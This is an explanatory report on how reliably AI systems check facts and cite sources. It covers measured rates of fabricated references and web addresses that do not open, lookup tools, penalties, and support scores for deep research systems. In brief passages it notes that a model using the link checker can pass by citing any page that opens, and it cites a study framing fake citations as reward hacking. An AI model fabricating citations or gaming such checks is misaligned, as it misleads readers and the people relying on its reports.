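The ranking of checkers changed after Seo and colleagues corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous examples from the test data. MiniCheck had scored 73.4, just ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 72.7. After the changes, MiniCheck scored 81.2 and o1 scored 85.4, and MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth.

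These errors matter for GauntletScore because differences of less than a point separate the best systems on LLM-AggreFact. They matter most for AggreFact-CNN, GauntletScore's strongest dataset. In Seo and colleagues' sample of that dataset, corrections and removals reduced the number of unsupported claims from 47 to 21, the largest proportional drop for any dataset. The full test has only 57 unsupported claims from AggreFact-CNN, of which GauntletScore caught 33 and Reader A caught 21. If many of the 57 labels are wrong, some of GauntletScore's lead may come from matching the annotators' mistakes.

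Labels can also omit errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examines DeFacto, a collection of summaries in which people had marked factual errors. A language model proposed further errors and the researchers reviewed them, which raised the total from 1,627 to 2,131. Under the old labels, a checker that found one of the missing errors would have been penalized for a false alarm.

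### What agreement and disagreement tell a reader

A verdict is more likely to be right when checkers agree on it. On Kohli's main test, the nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items where they were unanimous, while the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the others. The entailment model and Qwen3 were right on 91.2% of the claims they agreed on, although neither was right on more than 81% overall. A reviewer with time for only some claims should start with the disputed ones.

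A unanimous panel deserves much less trust than its size suggests. If Kohli's judges had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, but the actual share was higher. Among the probes that Gorbett and colleagues tested, disagreement with a second model exposed only 39% to 43% of the better model's mistakes.

Asking models about opposite claims can reveal some of the remaining errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one, and two models that each accept both have made the same mistake. The share of false claims that both models accept is therefore at least the share of pairs on which this happens.

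The minimum can be far below the real figure. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models accepted in their answers was false, but the test could prove only that at least 2% to 11% was false. The test misses every case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. For example, two checkers that rely on Great Towers will accept that the Eiffel Tower is at most 325 metres tall and reject that it is taller, so their answers will be consistent but wrong.

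If two checkers judge the same claim by the same standard and disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But they may disagree over whether Gustave Eiffel designed the tower only because they read "designed" differently, and using different dates or sources can also cause disagreement. Niwa and colleagues therefore fix a reference date and a list of acceptable sources for each label. Two further annotators labelled 50 claims, each given with the passage behind the original judgement, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims. Having the same passage must have helped, because the annotators didn't have to search.

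When checkers disagree about a single claim, they should first compare their passages, dates and interpretations of the wording. If they still disagree, a more capable checker or an expert is likely to help more than another vote from a similar checker. Gorbett and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tried to identify false claims that two weaker probes had both accepted. A better probe trained to recognise true statements ranked these claims more accurately than a detector trained on the shared mistakes, scoring 0.90 against about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

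It is still unclear whether several checkers are worth the money, because none of these experiments gave a single checker the same budget as the panel. In a fair test, the best single checker would spend that budget on more searches or on splitting claims into parts. Experts would then need to label a random sample of all the claims without seeing any verdicts. A sample limited to disagreements, like the one in the study of SAFE, would miss the mistakes that the checkers share.

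## The case for looking up every reference outside the model

A program can check whether a book, paper or web page exists by searching a catalogue for its title and confirming that its identifier leads to the right entry. This takes seconds, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the search. People who favour this approach see no reason to rely on a model instead, since a model without access to the catalogue can only guess at what is in it.

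A lookup also avoids the main weakness of a panel of models, which is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Catalogues go wrong for other reasons, such as a journal that nobody indexed or a paper too new to have an entry. The lookup also has to come first, because nobody can check whether a source supports a sentence if the source doesn't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) points out that tests of citation support usually assume that the cited pages exist, which makes systems look more reliable than they are.

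### Four kinds of bad reference

An invented work has no record anywhere, but a failed search doesn't prove that a work was invented. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, reviewers called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no matching publication and the reference also contained provably false details. They didn't count a reference that only left out authors or a venue if the rest was correct and identified the work.

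A reference can also combine a real record with the wrong details, so its link opens normally. *Paper Pilot* (2026) tested how GPT-5.2 cites when it drafts scientific text, including on topics for which it had no supporting evidence. The model fabricated 34 of its 135 distinct citations. Seven had identifiers that don't exist on arXiv, a repository of preprints (papers posted before peer review). The other 27 had real identifiers with invented attributions. One, supposedly a 2011 paper by "Kwiatkowska et al.", led to an unrelated bioinformatics paper. To catch these 27, a program has to open the link and compare the authors and year with the record. With the system's own evidence controls switched on, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini fabricated none of their 168 distinct citations.

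A dead link leads to a page that once existed. Dead links are common on the web, whether a person or a model writes the citation. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. A reader may still be able to check the claim in an archived copy.

An invented quotation is harder to look up because its supposed source may be real. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony in the appeal. A catalogue of court cases wouldn't reveal that kind of error, so someone has to search the trial record for the testimony.

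### Web addresses that don't open

Rao and colleagues used two sets of questions to measure how often models cite web addresses that lead nowhere. The first, DRBench, has 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Other researchers had already collected answers to these from many models, and Rao and colleagues analysed the answers from ten of those models. They report a total of 53,090 addresses, but their counts for the ten models add up to 23,269, so the larger figure probably includes models they excluded. The second set, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues put these to three models and collected 168,021 addresses.

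They call an address "non-resolving" if it returns an error or the connection fails. They then look for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the address is "stale". If not, they call it hallucinated:

*hallucinated addresses = addresses that don't open − addresses that don't open but have an archived copy*

These are the results for DRBench. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

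| System | Addresses | Don't open | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
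| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

This is where their headline figures come from: 3% to 13% of addresses hallucinated and 5% to 18% not opening.

Rao and colleagues also conclude that deep research systems, which search in many steps and write long reports, hallucinate web addresses more often than models that do an ordinary search, with pooled rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. But Google's system supplied almost three quarters of the deep research addresses, at an average of 113 per question, so the pooled deep research rate mostly reflects that product. OpenAI's deep research system had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't confirm this from outside the system.

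About 110 of the addresses in the four smaller OpenAI samples didn't open, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If the models had been citing old search results, the archive should have copies of some of those pages. It looks more likely that the models made up the addresses.

On ExpertQA, Rao and colleagues report only how many addresses didn't open, which was 8.2% overall. The rate varied by field and model:

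| Field | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.3% | 11.7% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Classical studies | 7.1% | 13.8% | 7.6% | 11.1% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 17.4% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| Psychology | 14.7% | 8.6% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| Economics | 6.1% | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Business | 5.0% | 6.6% | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Claude's rate of dead addresses in medicine is more than four times its 4.0% rate in mathematics. Rao and colleagues think medical pages may move or disappear more often as guidelines change. The differences between fields probably have little to do with models inventing addresses, because the researchers took the addresses in this experiment from the records of each provider's search tool. A dead address in those records suggests an outdated search index.

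GPT-5.1's overall rate of 8.5% for non-working web addresses also depends on how the researchers counted Reddit addresses, which made up 18% of the total. Reddit blocks rapid automated checks, and Rao and colleagues opened some of these addresses by hand, then counted all of them as working. Without Reddit, the rate is 10.4%.

### How urlhealth works

Rao and colleagues turned their method into a free tool, urlhealth, which is 83 lines of Python and doesn't use a language model. It checks each address as follows:

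1. It asks the web server for the page's headers, which show whether the page is there without downloading it. If the server refuses that kind of request, it asks for the whole page.
2. If the server returns code 200, the normal code for success, the address is "live".
3. If the server returns code 404, for a missing page, the tool searches the Wayback Machine. An address with an archived copy is "dead", and one without is "likely hallucinated".
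4. Any other code or a failed connection makes the address "unknown".

They then gave three models the tool to use while answering 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The models could check their addresses, replace the bad ones and check again. Claude and GPT-5.1 used the tool alongside web search. Gemini had to search first and check in a separate turn, because Google's interface didn't allow both at once.

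| Model | Didn't open, without the tool | Didn't open, with the tool | "Dead" plus "likely hallucinated", with the tool | "Unknown", with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The fall from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 is their main result, but their more detailed figures don't quite agree with it. In those figures, 0.6% covers only dead addresses, and another 1.8% are likely hallucinated. The detailed figures cover every address the model proposed, so they may include some it later dropped. Even a fall from 16.0% to 2.4% would be a large improvement for such a simple tool.

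The experiment didn't test whether the replacement pages supported the answers. When the tool reports a dead link, a model can pass the check by citing any page that opens.

The tool also worked badly with a small model. In early tests, GPT-5-nano called urlhealth but then proposed the same flagged addresses again. After up to 14 rounds, 48 hallucinated addresses remained, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers weren't live. A developer can easily fix this by having the program delete the addresses that failed the check, instead of relying on the model to remove them.

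### Is 3% to 13% a lower bound?

The rates of invented addresses that Rao and colleagues report aren't necessarily the conservative lower bound they describe. Their definition counts a real page as hallucinated if it disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved it. They acknowledge in a footnote that missing copies "over-count hallucinated ones", yet they list this among the reasons for calling the rates a lower bound.

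Suppose 100 addresses don't open, of which 60 once led to real pages and 40 were invented. If the archive has copies of 80% of the real pages, the method will identify 48 addresses as stale. It will count the other 12 as invented, and so report 52 hallucinated addresses instead of 40.

Some errors go the other way. Many sites show a normal page even for addresses that never existed, so an invented address there counts as live. Rao and colleagues also left out addresses that returned code 403, which usually means the site is blocking automated visitors, but some of those pages might not exist.

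To see how much this mattered, they opened 600 of the "unknown" addresses in a real browser. Only 11% were dead, and among those with code 403, only 0.3% were. They take this as support for the lower bound. The test shows that they missed some dead addresses, though not many, but it doesn't cover real pages that nobody archived. The 3% to 13% is therefore better read as an estimate that could be too high or too low. They could measure the error by taking dead pages known to have existed and counting how many are missing from the archive.

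### References written from memory

Models without web search invent references far more often than models with it. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it in full. A program searched four indexes for each title, and people reviewed the close matches. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that was in none of the indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

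The rates of invented references ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. It invented 21.3% of the references it did give, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom declined. Developers comparing models therefore need refusal rates too.

Finding a real paper and describing it correctly turned out to be separate skills:

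| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors right, among those | Everything right, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |

When a citation's author list was wrong, the model had usually named the first author correctly and made up the others. A reader who searches for the title will find the paper and may not notice the made-up names.

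Published rates of hallucinated references vary widely, partly because researchers use different rules for matching a reference to a record. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and checked 69,557 of them against three databases. He counted a reference as hallucinated unless it scored at least 80 out of 100 for similarity to a real record, and he reports rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

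That threshold is too strict. More than half of the "hallucinated" references (58.3%) scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model search the web for 75 references in that range, it found 71 to be real. If references in that range count as real, the models' hallucination rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%, and the overall rate drops from about 42% to 17%. The ranking also changes, with GPT-5-nano falling from second best to fifth and Kimi K2.5 from sixth to last.

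With either threshold, Naser found that GPT-5-mini did better than the older GPT-4o-mini but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, so a newer model isn't always safer. With the strict threshold, rates were lowest for AI and language processing (26.6%) and highest for structural engineering (50.1%), perhaps because models were trained on much less of the engineering literature.

All ten models also invented references more often when Naser asked for "recent and influential" ones than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. He reports rates of 74.1% and 55.0%. Both are higher than the overall rate of about 42%, which is impossible if all three rates cover the same references, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. When he asked the same questions without requesting references, the models gave none in 3,030 answers.

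Naser also found some support for comparing several models. Of the titles that only one model suggested, 16.5% matched a real record, compared with 87.4% of those that two models suggested. Models seldom invent the same title, even though they often share other wrong answers. Agreement between models could therefore help where no good database exists. Otherwise, a lookup is cheaper than asking a second model and finds real papers that only one model suggested.

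### Copying the record

Web search makes models less likely to invent references outright but leaves many smaller errors. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 papers. They gave the models each paper's title and first author or authors, let them search the web, and required each reference in BibTeX, a format that divides it into fields such as author, year and page numbers.

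The models got 83.6% of the fields right and invented only 1.8%. Most of the other errors were omissions. Only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. Accuracy was 92.7% for famous papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, although the models searched for nearly all the new ones. This suggests they relied on memory for much of what they got right.

A program can avoid these errors by copying the publisher's record. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool called clibib for this. It takes an identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent number for a publication), and fetches the record through the server of the reference manager Zotero. They tried it in two ways. In one, the model called the tool while it was searching. In the other, the model wrote its reference, a program fetched the record, and the model corrected the reference field by field.

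| Model | Search only | Tool during the search | Correction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | Not tested | 94.9% |

Correcting references afterwards raised the share with no errors from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been right, compared with 4.8% when the models used the tool during the search.

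Two features of the experiment favour the tool. Rao and Callison-Burch used clibib to collect many of the correct answers, so a reference copied from clibib was likely to match. When references were corrected afterwards, the program took the paper's address or DOI from the benchmark's data, whereas a model using the tool during its search had to find the paper itself. A real system would also have to find the paper, and would sometimes fetch the record of a different one.

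Some records are missing even when the identifier is good. When the models called the lookup tool themselves, 11.1% of lookups found nothing. The rate was 18.2% for AI papers, many of which lack a DOI or aren't indexed yet.

### Invented references in published papers

People who use these models don't always check the references before publishing. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They looked up each title in two large indexes, removed sources that weren't academic, and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

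Some real references never match because of formatting errors or gaps in the indexes. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the rate of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (a biology repository), 1.91% on SSRN (mostly social science and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central (published biomedical papers). Assuming the trend continued to December, they estimate about 147,000 invented references in these four collections in 2025.

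This method can't show which references are invented. The excess may also come partly from other changes since 2022, such as more citations to very new papers that the indexes lack. But the excess rose more in fields where papers show more signs of AI writing, as we would expect if language models were the main cause. Most of the increase came from papers with a few bad references each, so removing a small number of fraudulent papers wouldn't solve the problem.

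A separate audit in *The Lancet* identified individual fabricated references and found far fewer. According to Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the audit found that one biomedical paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. Even the smallest of these increases is about nine times the *Lancet* rate for 2025. The audit counted a reference only if its identifier led to a different work and its title was missing from the databases, so it would have missed fabricated references without an identifier. The true figure may be between the two, but both studies found a steep rise.

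Existing checks miss most references to work that doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still present. According to Badalova and Mayr, final checks at ACL 2026, a major conference on language processing, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted.

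### Bans and fines

In May 2026, arXiv announced a penalty for authors who don't check what a language model has written. Research Information quotes the penalty as "a one-year ban from arXiv", after which arXiv will take the author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. The rule applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked the model's output. Examples include hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to change a summary.

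Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced this on X. Aaron Tay, a university librarian, notes that it didn't appear on a formal arXiv page. TechSpot reports that moderators must verify the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban and that authors can appeal. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the same threshold to CERN Courier (2026).

Experts on research integrity welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). More than three quarters of invented references get past moderation, so enforcement will mostly depend on someone reporting a paper. The ban may still make authors more careful.

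Courts also hold the person who signs a document responsible. In a recent Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules after AI-generated legal authorities appeared in a brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

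### What a failed lookup proves

With penalties like these, a false accusation can do serious harm, and current reference checkers wrongly flag many references. Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. The researchers had checked the references by hand and found 71 good ones and 33 with problems, including wrong titles, mismatched authors and bad DOIs.

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
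|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the good references. If it did the same on 1,000 typical arXiv references, of which about four might be invented, it would flag about 500 good references to catch those four. The test covered only three documents, which may have been harder than usual. Even so, a "not found" result from such a tool is not the incontrovertible evidence that arXiv requires.

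A fact-check stage can avoid some of these errors. The tools often misread references in PDFs, but the stage can have the answering model supply the title, authors and identifier as separate fields. It can also search several indexes and send the remaining failures to a person. Gaps in the indexes are harder to avoid, especially in law. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), checks on legal citations ended without a decision almost a hundred times as often as checks on academic ones. The study reports a fabrication rate of 17.87% for legal questions with a neutral prompt, but the true rate may be higher because this figure excludes citations that nobody could verify.

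Paywalls and blocked pages cause a similar problem on the web. With urlhealth, 10% to 20% of addresses remained "unknown". When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 600 unknown addresses in a browser, 32% showed a normal page and 57% showed a paywall or another block on a working site. A product can reasonably keep such a citation if it tells the reader it couldn't check the page. Deleting every unknown address would remove many real sources, particularly from academic publishers, whose sites often block automated visitors.

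The catalogues are also becoming less reliable. Once several papers have cited the same invented work, Google Scholar may list it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. Their method accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so it would have missed some invented works. A careful lookup should therefore require a record from the publisher or a copy of the work, because another paper's reference list may repeat the same mistake.

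Even a perfect lookup would accept a real paper that has nothing to do with the sentence citing it, so a person or a program also has to read the source.

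## How often the cited source supports the sentence

A citation can link to a working page on the right subject that still doesn't support the sentence. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked all three things in reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. But only 39% to 77% of the citations led to a page that supported the facts in the sentence.

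Other measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from 7% to 94%, partly because the systems differ and partly because the researchers measured different things.

### Scores for deep research systems

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents the 100 research questions that Rao and colleagues later used to look for web addresses that don't open. To score a report's citations, the benchmark uses a language model to list each statement with the page it cites and remove duplicates. A program then downloads the page, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answers yes or no to whether its text supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of yes answers.

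| System | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4% | 8.4 |

These systems date from early 2025. Even those with good scores produce some bad citations, about three in a typical Perplexity report and about 25 in a Gemini one. The score also excludes statements without a citation, so a system can do well by citing only what is easy to support.

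Du and colleagues compared the benchmark's scores for report quality with the opinions of more than 70 annotators, but that comparison didn't cover the verdicts on citations. PaperNotes' *DeepResearch Bench*, a summary of a later version of the paper, lists slightly lower citation accuracies (75% to 83%) for the Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI products. It also lists an open system running GPT-5 whose citation accuracy was only 32.9%, although its reports scored a little higher for quality than Gemini's.

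*DRACO* (2026), the benchmark that Microsoft used for Critique, also has a citation score, but it measures whether a response meets experts' criteria for citations, not how often the cited sources support the sentences. Each task has about 39 criteria written by experts, of which about five concern citations, mainly to primary sources. Gemini 3 Pro marks each criterion as met or unmet. On citations, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.6%, Gemini Deep Research 51.5%, and OpenAI's o3 deep research model 45.8%.

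A report can lose points on this benchmark for citing a newspaper instead of a company filing, even if the newspaper fully supports the sentence. It can also earn points for citing the right filing once, even if other sentences cite pages that don't support them. So the small gain in citation quality that Microsoft reported for Critique doesn't show how many more sentences were supported by their cited sources. The tasks also came from Perplexity's users, which may favour Perplexity's product.

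### Working links and unsupported facts

Onweller and colleagues, who work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, measured support more directly. A program divides each report into sentences, matches them with their citations and fetches the pages. A language model then judges the facts, numbers and dates in each sentence against the page. These are some of the results:

| Model | Links that work | Pages on topic | Facts supported |
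|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse than the versions before them, so a newer model doesn't necessarily cite better.

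Two of the rules make this test strict. If a passage has one citation at the end, the program applies that citation to every uncited sentence before it, whether or not the model meant it to cover them all. The judge also considers each page separately, so when two pages each support half a sentence, both citations fail. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

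The paper describes 130 research questions, but each model was probably tested on only 30. The share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth (83.3%, 90.0%, 96.7% and so on).

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were also tested with different limits on how much they could search. With a limit of two tool calls, the cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's citations and 80.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, the figures were 16.7% and 57.9%. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop occurred between two calls and ten. The shares of working links and relevant pages hardly changed for either model.

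Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. Their explanation is plausible, but a longer search may also lead a model to write more specific claims and put several citations on one sentence, which the page-by-page rule penalises. The decline in both models gives developers a good reason to test whether more searching helps, but its size is uncertain because several of Claude's percentages would fit samples of only 40 to 50 citations.

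### Summaries written with the source at hand

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, tests models on an easier task than deep research, because they don't have to find their sources. Each model receives one article and summarises it using only that article. The test has more than 7,700 articles, from news stories to technical manuals. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. If a model declines to summarise an article, that article doesn't count.

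Hobbs and Hinson quote the results of October 22, 2026, in which Vectara's detector flagged between 6.5% and 19.2% of the summaries by the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models. It flagged only 5.6% of those by GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. It flagged 12.1% of the summaries by Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 7.0% of those by the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These are shares of whole summaries, so they can't be compared with rates per sentence. Suppose every summary makes ten claims, the errors are independent, and the detector flags any summary with at least one error. A rate of 12.1% would then mean about 1.3% of the claims lacked support. A model that writes longer summaries has more chances to make a mistake, which is one reason Vectara also publishes the average length.

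The detector makes mistakes too, so small differences on the leaderboard may come from the detector instead of the models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers with ties to Vectara, introduces another automatic judge, which uses hallucinations that people have already labelled in other summaries of the same articles. Its verdicts matched people's notably more often than those of existing automatic methods did.

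### What journalists found

The largest audit by professionals is the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages.

AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports serious sourcing problems in 31% of the assistants' answers, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. Counting problems of every kind, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. The European Broadcasting Union's press release (EBU, 2025) gives a figure of 76% for Gemini, more than double the rate of any other assistant, and attributes this largely to poor sourcing. It also notes some improvement since an earlier BBC study.

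The 31% is a share of answers, not citations, so an answer with nine good citations and one bad one could still count as a failure. The journalists were also judging what a news organisation would accept, which is a broader standard than whether a page supports a sentence. The assistants have changed a good deal since the audit, and DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the organisers were looking for ways to repeat it regularly.

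A similar audit in medicine would need several experts to check each claim and a rule for settling their disagreements, because even people trained in the subject can disagree about whether a source supports a claim, as Deka and Singh's students did.

### Which agent made the mistake

A developer can't tell from any of these scores which part of a system to fix. Deep research systems often divide the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Each step can introduce an error in a fact or its citation.

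Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, test each agent against its own inputs instead of testing the final report against the web. They assume that the inputs are correct and ask only whether the agent used them faithfully and kept their citations. GPT-5 mini does the judging. For each sentence that needs a citation, the test works like this:

1. The judge copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
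2. The judge identifies which of those passages have citations, and the program sets the others aside. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*, because the agent relied on material that had no source.
3. The judge looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
4. The program keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is *insufficient citations*, because the agent left out a source that the sentence needs.

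A made-up sentence about the Eiffel Tower shows how a citation that once supported a sentence can stop supporting it. In this example, page A is a news story about a new antenna on the tower, and page B is a history of the tower's construction that doesn't give its height.

| Step | Sentence | Cites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The searcher summarises page A | "A new antenna raised the tower from 324 to 330 metres in March 2022." | A | Correct |
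| The researcher merges it with page B | "The tower, begun in 1887, reached 330 metres when it got a new antenna in March 2022." | A, B | Correct |
| The orchestrator shortens it | "Begun in 1887, the tower now stands 330 metres tall." | B | Insufficient citations |
| The orchestrator rewrites it again | "Begun in 1887, the tower has grown steadily to 330 metres." | B | Hallucination |

The shortened sentence is still true, but the page it cites, page B, doesn't support the height. The citation would pass a check of its link and topic, because page B is a real page about the tower. The last version adds "steadily", although the inputs describe only a single increase of six metres.

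### Error rates in three open systems

Hirsch and colleagues applied the test to the three systems that led DeepResearch Bench's open-source ranking in May 2026. They used 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. The table gives the share of sampled output with a mistake:

| Agent | AI-Q (Nvidia) | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, word-for-word extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
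| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | None | None |
| Reporter, which drafts chapters | None | 61.6% | None |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The agents that handled one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had almost none. AI-Q's search summaries cover several pages at once, and 62.0% of their sampled sentences had a mistake.

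The systems also use different models. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 for its orchestrator but a small open model, Nemotron Nano 30B, for its researcher. TrajectoryKit uses gpt-oss-20b, also a small open model, for everything. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that a model's capability explains much of the difference in the kinds of error, though they didn't test this by swapping models. Capability can't explain everything, because MS-Agent's nearly faultless summaries came from GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in that system, so combining sources seems to be difficult in itself.

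### Tracing errors back from the report

An agent can make many mistakes that never reach the reader, so Hirsch and colleagues also worked backwards from the final reports. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each sentence that failed, they tested the orchestrator first. If it had made an error, they attributed the failure to it and stopped. Otherwise, they traced the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and tested that agent the same way.

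In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors were traced to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher, even though the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. This may be because many of the researcher's mistakes never enter the report. But the method also makes this result more likely, because it stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

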